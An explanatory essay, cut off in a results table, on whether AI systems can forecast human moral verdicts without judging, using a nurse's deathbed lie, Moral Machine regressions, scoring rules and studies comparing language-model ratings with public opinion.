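# Can AI Predict Moral Judgments Without Making Them?

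## What is the difference between predicting a moral judgment and making one?

A computer system can estimate how people will judge an act, such as whether a jury will call it blameworthy or what share of the public will call it wrong. Artificial intelligence researchers began studying such estimates when language models arrived, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes early research on whether these models could reproduce human moral judgments. One system, Delphi, was trained on 1.75 million such judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. A system of this kind may come to predict quite well what people will say about an act, but whether it then makes moral judgments of its own, or would need to, is a separate question.

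In an invented case, a woman dying in hospital asks for her son, who was killed in a road accident an hour earlier. The nurse at the bedside knows this, but tells her that he is on his way. Someone describes the scene to 100 people and asks each whether the lie was acceptable. Seventy say yes and thirty say no.

Each of those answers is a verdict, meaning a person's, jury's or court's answer to whether an act is right, wrong, acceptable or blameworthy. The 70 to 30 split is a verdict distribution, meaning the share of a stated population that gives each possible verdict. The population has to be stated because 100 hospice nurses might split differently from 100 priests.

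### Four questions about one lie

It is easy to run together four questions about the nurse:

- The one-person question: how likely is a person drawn at random from this population to say "acceptable"?
- The panel question: how likely is a majority of an 11-person panel to say it?
- The model question: how likely is a particular language model to answer "acceptable" when someone asks it about the lie?
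- The moral question: was the lie acceptable?

If the 100 people represent the population faithfully, the answer to the one-person question is 0.70. The panel question takes one more step. Suppose that the panel's members come at random from a large population and that each votes without hearing the others, so that each has a 0.70 chance of voting "acceptable" whatever the rest do. The binomial formula then gives the chance of exactly k such votes:

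P(k) = C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k)

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members they are. A majority means six or more, so the terms from k = 6 to k = 11 add up to the answer:

0.132 + 0.220 + 0.257 + 0.200 + 0.093 + 0.020 ≈ 0.92

With 101 members instead of 11, the figure would exceed 0.999, even though no member would know any more about the lie. This result depends on the members judging independently. If they confer beforehand and all follow the first speaker, the panel is in effect one person and the figure falls back to 0.70.

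Both numbers are verdict forecasts, which are probabilities for the verdicts that specified people will give. One can check them against the verdicts those people later give.

Predicting how people will judge the nurse's lie does not settle whether it was acceptable. Someone among the thirty who called it unacceptable may well guess that 70% of people accept it, and give a 0.92 probability that the panel will too. She can do this without contradicting herself because her forecast is about other people and her verdict is about the nurse. To conclude from "70% accept the lie" that "the lie was acceptable", she would need a further premise, such as that an act is acceptable whenever most people say so. That premise is itself a moral claim, and it cannot be derived from a count of answers about the nurse. It must also specify a population. If 70% of one town and 40% of the next accept the lie,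 the premise gives opposite answers until someone decides whose majority counts.

The seventy answers may still be evidence. A person who is unsure about the lie can reasonably give some weight to the fact that most others accept it. But she has to decide how much, and in deciding she is doing something other than forecasting. From here on, "moral judgment" means taking one's own stand on whether an act is right or wrong, as opposed to reporting the stand of others. Philosophers dispute what taking a stand requires, and some deny that moral sentences are true or false. Either way, the report "seventy people said that the lie was acceptable" is true or false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on this point in its design of a predictor.

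### What the model itself answers

The model question concerns a model verdict, which is the answer a model gives when someone asks whether an act is wrong, rather than what people think of it. The survey does not determine this verdict either. A model with the survey in its prompt could answer "acceptable" every time, never, or in 70 runs out of 100.

An experiment with a biased coin shows how much predicting an outcome can differ from producing one. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the probability that the coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability the model assigned to "H" as its next output was often far from the value stated in the prompt. The results were much closer when the model wrote out the distribution or produced a sequence of 30 flips.

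The same thing happened with survey questions. Meister et al. measured the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. GPT-4's written estimates of the distribution scored 0.229 on average, better than the 0.363 from assigning equal shares to every option. When it simply answered the questions, the probabilities it gave to the options scored 0.550, worse than equal shares. GPT-4 is an old model, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same tendency on nine newer tasks, with exceptions. Centaur-70B, which the benchmark classes as a behaviour model, ranked second at simulating individual answers and last at stating the distribution.

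In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum, each with the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable. They gave each dilemma to a model once for every human judgment of it, then took the absolute difference between the share of commenters and the share of model runs that found the behaviour acceptable. If 70% of people and 99% of runs called the nurse's lie acceptable, the difference would be 0.29. The models came close to the human shares when people nearly agreed, but the difference averaged about 0.34 for the GPT models when people split almost evenly. In those split cases, even the best models often defaulted to a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

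Lopsided answers are a fault in a simulation of the public, but they are not necessarily an error if the AI is making its own judgment. A person who thinks the nurse did nothing wrong will say so every time, and we don't expect her to say the opposite three times out of ten. An AI that had taken a stand would also answer consistently, but a mere habit of output could produce the same pattern.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison because the experimenters asked the same model differently worded questions about the same situation. In each situation, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, a relative, or someone in between. The experimenters asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether "you" report it. The median share of "yes" answers to the question about rightness was above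 0.9 in every model. The share was considerably lower for the question about people, and it fell as the relationship between the culprit and the witness became closer. For example, when the burglar was the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting him is right but that people do not do it. The models' answers about what they would do followed their answers about rightness.

A limitation of this study here is that its predictions concern what people do rather than what they judge right. A person can think reporting a friend is right and still keep quiet, so the model's prediction and its own judgment don't address the same question. The study does show that a model's own answer can differ from its prediction about people.

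### Disagreement or ignorance

A figure of 0.70 can also come from two quite different states of knowledge. Suppose that one forecaster has seen the survey and knows that people disagree about the nurse. A second is forecasting the answers of a small religious order. She knows that its members always answer alike, but she does not know which way they will go on this case, and she is 70% confident that it will be "acceptable". Asked about one random member of their respective groups, both forecasters say 0.70. Other questions pull them apart:

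| Chance that... | People disagree, and the forecaster knows the split | People all agree, and the forecaster is unsure which way |
|---|---|---|
| one person says "acceptable" | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| a majority of 11 says it | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| two people give the same verdict | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| a second person says "acceptable" once the first has | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Statisticians call the uncertainty in the middle column aleatoric and the uncertainty in the right-hand column epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who does not know whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be exactly as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but only the first person can look up the answer. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster who is quite certain that the chance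 of rain is 50%.

Most real forecasts contain both reducible and irreducible uncertainty. If the 100 people are a random sample from a large population, the standard error of the 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 62% or 78%. Asking more people would reduce this sampling uncertainty but not the disagreement among them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that describing each case in more detail can also make seemingly irreducible uncertainty reducible. For example, a forecaster who learns that the next respondent has worked in a hospice for twenty years no longer has to treat her as a random member of the public.

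A system often outputs a probability with no label for what it represents. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers in natural language processing sometimes read the same output as the model's confidence and sometimes as variation among people, and that the two readings call for different tests. If the output is confidence, about 90 of every 100 predictions made at 0.9 should be correct. If it is variation, the probabilities for each item should match the shares of people who choose each answer. An even split between two answers might therefore mean that people disagree or that the prediction is unreliable. The paper concludes that one distribution should not have to represent both.

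The problem is worse with moral questions because "acceptable: 0.70" can also mean 70% confidence that the lie really was acceptable. Testing that reading would require an answer key. A survey can provide one for what people say, but it can provide one for the moral question only if somebody first judges that the majority is right.

### Why a model's answer is ambiguous

Language models' answers can be interpreted in more than one way because of how developers train the models. In the first stage, pre-training, a model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. Where it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples at this stage in the billions or trillions. Many documents on the web contain people's opinions of one another's conduct, so predicting the next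 words often means predicting somebody's verdict. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with example answers and rewards. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the outputs that human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward answers that they have checked are correct. They have no comparable check for a judgment about the nurse's lie, so the preferences of raters and developers have more influence on the model's answer.

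Suppose a model trained in this way answers "acceptable". The answer can be read as a prediction of a likely continuation of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends a similar view, in which pre-training produces a model that can simulate many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then talk with the Assistant much as they might talk with a character in a story. But the paper also supports reading the answer as a moral judgment, since Marks and his co-authors think it sensible to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and values, and expect these to explain much of the system's behavior. They are unsure how complete their account is.

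Even on the forecast reading, the answer would be a forecast of what the Assistant says. It would not be a verdict forecast as defined above, because it refers to no stated population and post-training has moved it away from the mix of opinions in the original text. Asking the model what the public thinks of the nurse is a better way to find out than inferring it from the model's own answer.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether models internally represent their in-character claims as true. The models played historical figures who held beliefs now known to be false, such as Darwin's belief in the ether. The study used probes, simple classifiers that separate true from false statements by the model's internal activity, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. After training on 300 in-character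 answers per figure, Llama 3.3 70B played its parts convincingly, but the scores of statements the figures would have believed rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model maintained these statements 14% of the time. Deeper training, which starts from a written description of the character's outlook, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then maintained the statements 62% of the time.

These claims were mostly factual rather than moral, and the experimenters acknowledge that their probes may detect something like a sentence's plausibility instead of belief. The results are therefore far from a finding about moral stands. Still, the same sentence can evidently come from a shallow performance or from something more settled, and a reader who sees only the sentence can't tell which.

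### Three questions in one

Whether AI can predict moral judgments without making them is at least three questions. One is whether accurate prediction requires the ability to judge. Perhaps nobody could predict how people will react to new versions of the case (the son is alive but refuses to come; the nurse lies to avoid a scene) without some grasp of what makes a lie kind or cowardly. If so, a system without that grasp should fail on unfamiliar cases, so experiments can partly answer this question.

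Another question is whether accurate prediction amounts to judgment, and a perfect score would not settle it. A lawyer may correctly predict, with great moral insight, that an appeal court will uphold a ruling she considers unjust. Her skill at prediction may depend on her capacity for judgment, but her prediction is not her judgment of the ruling. One can therefore hold that prediction needs this capacity while denying that predicting is judging.

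Accurate prediction does not remove the need for judgment. Even if the hospital knew from a flawless forecast that 70% of the public would accept the lie, it would still have to decide whether its nurses may tell such lies, and whether the answer should depend on the public, the patients or neither.

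## How does a system turn past verdicts into probabilities?

A system that forecasts verdicts starts with cases that people have already judged. Someone describes each case in a form that a computer can process, and an algorithm searches for a formula that links the descriptions to the verdicts. The formula can then calculate a probability from the description of a new case. In the simplest working example, the formula has only 22 adjustable numbers.

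### Forecasting choices about driverless cars

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected opinions about unavoidable accidents through a website called the Moral Machine. A visitor sees a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Its dilemmas vary nine factors: humans or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, fit or unfit, and high or low social status.

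Awad and colleagues used these decisions to describe average preferences. For example, averaged over all the other factors, the probability that visitors spared a young character was 0.49 higher than for an old one. To predict what people will choose when a girl is jaywalking and two old men are not, a system has to combine the factors in one formula, because each average describes only one factor.

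Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, built one with logistic regression, a standard method for turning a weighted sum into a probability. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model has these features:

- the number of characters of each of 20 types in a group, such as man, girl, old woman, female doctor, homeless person, criminal or dog
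- whether the car must swerve to save the group
- whether the group is crossing illegally

Every feature has a weight. Adding up the weights that apply to a group gives the value v of saving it, and the difference between the two values gives the forecast:

P(save group 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v₁ − v₂))

Equal values give 0.50. An advantage of 1 gives 0.73, and an advantage of 2 gives 0.88.

Suppose, for illustration, the weights are 1.3 for a girl, 0.3 for an old man, −0.3 for a group that the car must swerve to save, and −1.0 for a group crossing illegally. The car is heading for a girl who is crossing against the light, and it can save her by swerving into two old men who are crossing legally.

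v(girl) = 1.3 − 0.3 − 1.0 = 0

v(old men) = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

P(save the girl) = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.35

Without the traffic light, the girl's side would have no penalty and a value of 1.0. The predicted probability that a visitor saves her would then rise to 0.60.

In the real model, nobody sets the weights by hand. An algorithm adjusts them until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices that visitors actually made. Agrawal and colleagues fitted their models on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest:

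| Model | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Swerving and crossing signal only | 0.630 |
| Characters only | 0.719 |
| Characters, swerving and crossing signal | 0.756 |
| The same, with further features added after studying its errors | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Looking up what most visitors chose in each dilemma | 0.804 |

The last row is roughly a ceiling. Visitors who face the same dilemma choose differently, so even someone who always knows the majority's choice will be wrong about the minority. The figure is slightly too high because the researchers calculated it on the same decisions that filled the lookup table. The 22-weight formula covers more than four-fifths of the distance from a coin toss, at 0.50, to this ceiling.

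A fitted formula can be more reliable than the raw count for a single case. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the humans. The neural network predicted 16.8% for the first dilemma, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the 99.4% count was noise.

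The same approach can forecast individuals' choices. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) replaced the characters with abstract features such as "female", "old" and "doctor", so that a choice about a female doctor is also evidence about how a visitor treats women and doctors in general. They gave each visitor her own weights, which they assumed to lie around her group's average. They fitted the model to eight choices per visitor and tested it on the next five, where it did better than versions without the group structure or the individual weights. Visitors also took longer over dilemmas with forecasts near 0.50, which suggests that the model had identified the cases people find hard.

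### Does the regression make a moral judgment?

The model does not make moral judgments, although the names of its parts might suggest that it does. Agrawal and colleagues call the character weights utilities, and they call the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing deontological principles, after the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. But the penalty for jaywalking is the number that best reproduces the visitors' clicks. If visitors had preferred to save jaywalkers, the same algorithm would have produced a bonus, and nothing in the system would have prevented this. Unlike a person who rejects the nurse's lie but expects most people to accept it, the regression has no opinion that could differ from its forecast.

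This is the clearest evidence that some moral verdicts can be forecast without the forecaster making a moral judgment. The researchers arguably supplied some judgment themselves, because they knew that age and traffic lights matter to people. When the regression went wrong on dilemmas that set criminals against animals, Agrawal and colleagues recognised that participants were denying criminals a protection they gave to other humans, and added a feature for it. But the neural network reached the same accuracy from the raw character counts, the side of the car and the crossing signal, so it did not need anyone to explain the pattern.

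A more serious limitation is that both models work only if people have first turned each scene into a short list of numbers. For the nurse's lie, someone would have to decide whether "the patient will die within the hour" or "the son is already dead" belongs on the list. A system that reads the story itself would have to work out which facts matter without that help.

### Why counting correct predictions is not enough

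The accuracy figures above treat forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, since both favour the same choice. In the nurse example, where 70% of the population accepts the lie, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.95 would both count as correct because both predict the majority's verdict, even though 0.95 wrongly suggests that the public nearly agrees.

Scoring rules can tell them apart. Each compares the forecast f with the verdict of a person drawn at random. The Brier score is the squared error, (f − 1)² if she says "acceptable" and f² if she says "unacceptable". Log loss is −ln f in the former case and −ln(1 − f) in the latter, where ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better for both. Since 70% of people say "acceptable", the expected scores for a forecast of 0.70 are:

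Brier: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Log loss: −0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

The same calculation for other forecasts gives:

| Forecast of "acceptable" | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Names the majority verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | no |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.93 | yes |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | yes |

The forecast of 0.95 scores worse on both measures than a forecast of 0.50, which someone who knew nothing about the case would give. Log loss penalizes confident errors especially heavily because −ln(1 − f) grows without limit as f approaches 1.

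It is no accident that 0.70 has the best scores in the table. If q is the true share, the expected log loss is

L(f) = −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

and its slope is

L′(f) = (f − q) / (f(1 − f)).

The denominator is always positive, so the slope is negative when f is below q and positive when f is above it. The loss therefore falls until f reaches q and rises afterwards. The expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)², which is also smallest at f = q. Statisticians call both scores proper scoring rules because a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability she believes.

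Some natural-looking scores lack this property. Suppose that one scored each answer by the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 0.70 would have an expected error of 0.42, but a forecast of 1.00 would have only 0.30, so the score would reward exaggeration. (Comparing a forecast with the measured share of a whole group, as Russo and colleagues did for the forum dilemmas, does not have this problem, because there the distance is zero when the two shares match.)

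Even the best possible forecast for the nurse scores 0.21 and 0.61 rather than zero, because people disagree about her.

Calibration is a related test. A forecaster is well calibrated if the verdicts she gives a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues checked this for their neural network by fitting a line through its forecasts and the actual shares of visitors' verdicts. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and their line had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001.

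Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell cases apart. If a hospital asks about two kinds of lie in equal numbers, one that 95% of people accept and one that 45% accept, then 70% of all the verdicts are "acceptable". A forecaster who answers 0.70 every time is perfectly calibrated, even though she gives both kinds the same probability. Her expected Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who answers 0.95 for the first kind and 0.45 for the second has a better expected score, about 0.15.

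After training, developers can often repair poor calibration with temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score for each verdict before converting the scores to probabilities. The developer divides all these scores by one number, chosen to give the lowest log loss on cases with known human verdicts. In the nurse's case, dividing the scores by about 3.5 would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.70. This corrects general overconfidence, but it cannot change which verdict the model favours in any individual case.

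### Learning from real disputes

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) removed the need to code each case by hand. They collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply that the poster is wrong, the other party is wrong, everyone is, nobody is, or that they need more information. The collection contains 626,714 of these verdicts, with a median of eight per anecdote. In one anecdote, the poster shut the door on a salesperson before he could begin his pitch, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson.

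Lourie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models of the period, to read an anecdote and predict how the forum's users would divide among the verdicts. Models of this type normally output one probability for each verdict, which does not separate disagreement among people from the model's own uncertainty. Lourie and colleagues therefore changed the last step so that the model outputs a positive number, α, for each verdict. The relative sizes of these numbers give the expected shares, and their total, A, measures the model's confidence in those shares.

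In a version of the nurse's case with two verdicts, the pairs (70, 30) and (0.7, 0.3) both imply an expected share of 0.70. They differ in how much one vote changes the forecast for the next. The chance that the next person gives verdict j is

(αⱼ + votes for j so far) / (A + all votes so far).

After one "acceptable" vote, the pair (70, 30) gives a probability of 71/101, or about 0.70, that the next vote will also be "acceptable". The pair (0.7, 0.3) gives 1.7/2, or 0.85, because under this pair one vote is strong evidence of which way the population leans. Before any votes are seen, the probability of three "acceptable" votes in a row is 0.35 with the first pair and 0.54 with the second.

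Multiplying such steps together, and allowing for the different orders in which the votes could arrive, gives the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood:

P(Y | α) = [N! / ∏ⱼ Yⱼ!] × [Γ(A) / Γ(A + N)] × ∏ⱼ [Γ(αⱼ + Yⱼ) / Γ(αⱼ)]

Here Yⱼ is the number of votes for verdict j, N is the number of votes across all verdicts, ∏ means a product over all the verdicts, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the observed votes. Small totals fit best when anecdotes that the model treats as similar draw near-unanimous votes in opposite directions, and large totals fit best when those anecdotes all split about 70 to 30.

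This change lowered RoBERTa's log loss on new anecdotes only slightly, from 1.046 to 1.030. On a separate development set, training an ordinary last step on the vote shares worked equally well, so the improvement seems to come from using all the votes instead of the majority label. The Dirichlet version's advantage is that it gives separate estimates of disagreement and ignorance.

The score of 1.030 falls between 1.609, the score from giving each of the five verdicts a probability of one-fifth, and 0.742, the estimated best attainable score. Even a perfect forecaster would not score zero, because forum users disagree. Lourie and colleagues estimated the best score by imagining a forecaster who knows the true share of each verdict for every anecdote but not who will vote. Eight votes give only a rough idea of those shares, so the researchers used the votes on all anecdotes to estimate how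 divided the forum usually is. They combined this with each anecdote's own votes to get a range of plausible shares, then averaged the imagined forecaster's score over that range. In simulations that resembled the forum data but had known true shares, the method was off by about 0.1%.

The model's result is less impressive than a comparison with 1.609 suggests. Across the forum, 54.4% of verdicts blame the other party and 29.8% blame the author. Always predicting the overall shares of the five verdicts, without reading the anecdotes, would score roughly 1.13 if every vote counted equally. RoBERTa, which read the anecdotes, got only about a quarter of the way from that score to the best attainable one.

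The model did much better on a companion task of 10,000 pairs of short phrases describing actions, where crowd workers had chosen the less ethical action in each pair. Its log loss was 0.566, about two-thirds of the way from a coin toss (0.693) to the estimated best score (0.498). Lourie and colleagues suspect that the long anecdotes are hard mainly because their narratives are complex, and less because the models had failed to learn basic ethical judgments. Both models are old, so we can't infer much from these results about how well a current system would follow such a story.

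### Four ways to get a distribution from a language model

A current language model can answer a question about the nurse without special training on verdicts. But there are several ways to get a probability from it, and they measure different things.

| Method | What one does in the nurse's case | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probabilities | Offer the options "A: acceptable" and "B: unacceptable", then read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" | How strongly the model leans towards each answer |
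| Repeated sampling | Ask the same question 100 times and count the answers | How often the model gives each answer under particular settings |
| Stated percentage | Ask what share of a named population would accept the lie | The model's written estimate of what people think |
| Fine-tuning on survey shares | Train the model further on questions with known shares, then ask about the nurse | An estimate adjusted to real populations |

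One model could plausibly produce 0.98, 97 out of 100, 65% and 0.72 by these four methods without any malfunction.

The most direct method is to use the probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers. Before it produces each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) found that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 provided these probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and that the interfaces for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro provided none. Where the researchers could obtain the probabilities of "yes" and "no", most models put them close to 0 or 1.

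Repeated sampling works with any model, but how often each answer appears depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. At temperature 1, sampling a one-letter answer many times estimates its token probability. At lower temperatures, the most likely answer appears more often. An answer with a token probability of 0.70 would appear in 77% of samples at temperature 0.7 and in 99% at temperature 0.2. Using few samples also makes the estimates coarse. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used five per question, so an answer's share could be 0.6 or 0.8 but nothing in between.

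Changes in wording can also change the count. In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) put each of about 1,400 dilemmas to models in six formats, varying the phrasing and the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option looks completely certain if it is sampled in only one format, but its answer changes when the options are reordered.

Even with careful sampling, a model's answers may not split the way people's do. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models which character to sacrifice in every possible pair of 50 Moral Machine characters, using several wordings and both orders. The choices were often circular. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman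 rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking with random error. A model might therefore accept the nurse's lie in 70 of 100 samples because it mixes different standards, and nothing ensures that the mix matches the proportions found in any population.

Asking a model what percentage of people would choose each answer at least asks for the right quantity. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared these stated percentages with token probabilities as part of a benchmark of 20 datasets, including Moral Machine. For models trained to follow instructions, the stated percentages were consistently closer to human answers. For models without that training, the study used token probabilities directly. It also found that instruction training helps models match people where people mostly agree but hurts where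 people are divided, partly because it concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer answers.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of token probabilities and stated percentages. Three models were told which country's people to represent and given questions from the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the two methods ranked different answers highest. They were about equally good at finding the most common human answer, but they spread the rest differently. Stated percentages were somewhat too even, averaging between 0.83 and 0.87 on a measure that rises as answers become more evenly divided, compared with 0.77 for the human distributions. Token probabilities were far too lopsided, averaging between 0.17 and 0.51.

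A model that spreads its probabilities too evenly can seem knowledgeable when people's answers are also evenly spread. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely one model's stated distributions matched their answers, without telling the model whom to represent. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly and flat guesses fit them well. A stated "55% acceptable" that turns out to be right may likewise reflect a tendency towards cautious numbers rather than any information about the nurse.

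Liu and colleagues recommend blending the model's stated percentages with its token probabilities, giving the token probabilities just enough weight to keep the model's own top answer first. Across six models and three surveys, the blend's top answer matched the model's 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone, but the average distance from the human distributions grew from 28.8% to 33.8%. The blend may suit someone who wants one distribution that also describes how the model will behave. It makes a verdict forecast worse, because the forecast isn't meant to predict what the model would answer about the nurse.

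Fine-tuning a model on survey shares aims to reduce the error directly. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,362 survey questions with about 70,000 records of how particular groups had answered, and trained language models to predict those distributions. This reduced the gap between the models' predictions and the human answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups that were not in the training data. As in the Moral Machine regression, an algorithm adjusts numbers to bring its output closer to what people said. The language model can read the nurse's story directly, but it still needs surveys to learn how divided people tend to be.

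## How accurately can AI predict what the public will say?

In a 2023 study, the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues compared people's moral ratings of 464 acts with ratings from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The descriptions of the acts came from earlier psychology studies and ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation held across ages and genders, but disputes that such models can stand in for people in research.

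GPT-3.5 rated the acts itself rather than estimating what people would say, so the comparison treated the model's own judgments as predictions of other people's. Much of the later research does the same. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of curated scenarios.

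### Correlation and accuracy

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It does not measure how far apart they are. Suppose that a model estimates what percentage of the public would call each of four acts acceptable:

| Act | Public | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| B | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| C | 60 | 65 | +5 |
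| D | 80 | 95 | +15 |

Every estimate is wrong, by 10 points on average. But both columns have a mean of 50, and the model's distance from 50 is always 1.5 times the public's. With x for the public's figures and y for the model's, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − 50)(y − 50) / √(Σ(x − 50)² × Σ(y − 50)²) = 3000 / √(2000 × 4500) = 1.

For act D, the model leaves room for a dissenting minority of 5%, when the real minority is four times as large.

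A high correlation is also easy to achieve when some acts are plainly good and the rest plainly bad. Schröder and colleagues had people in the United States rate 30 of the acts from the 2023 study on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). No act had an average between −1.96 and +2.40. Simply labeling the acts people approved of +1 and the rest −1 gives a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages, the same as GPT-4o-mini's ratings. On these acts, the correlation therefore shows little more than that the model can tell good acts, such as rescuing a kitten, from bad ones, such as shaking a baby. GPT-4o-mini's rating was more extreme than the human average for 29 of the 30 acts, and it was off by about 0.9 points on average.

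Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found the same exaggeration in a larger study, published in *Scientific Reports*. They compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were high, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports clear gaps in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This is partly because an average over hundreds of people can fall anywhere, while a single answer is usually a round number. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently.

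Whether such errors are large depends on what they are compared with. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied to these criticisms with new data. They had 727 people, matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, rate 144 acts on a scale from −4 to +4. They then repeatedly split these people into two random halves and found that the two halves' mean ratings of an act differed by 0.23 points on average. Using a survey of about 360 people to predict the mean ratings of another such group would therefore produce errors of roughly this size.

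The models did worse than that. GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the four tested, at 0.97, but its mean squared error was 1.00, or a typical error of about one point. Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had a mean squared error of 0.57, or a typical error of about 0.75 points. Choosing between the two by correlation would mean choosing the less accurate one. GPT-3.5's typical error was about 1.4 points. Individual people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.35 around the average, so GPT-3.5 was about as far from the public's average as a person picked at random would be. GPT-5 and Qwen were closer, though not nearly as close as a second survey.

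### Changing one word

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models did well on the 2023 acts because the sentences resembled text they had met in training. They therefore rewrote the 30 acts so that the wording stayed almost the same while the meaning changed. They then asked 374 people to rate either the originals or the new versions, and put both to four models. Some of the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini were:

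| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
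| Closing the elevator before an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average. All four models changed theirs by less, and their match with people deteriorated:

| Model | Correlation with people, original acts | Correlation with people, reworded acts | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
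| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
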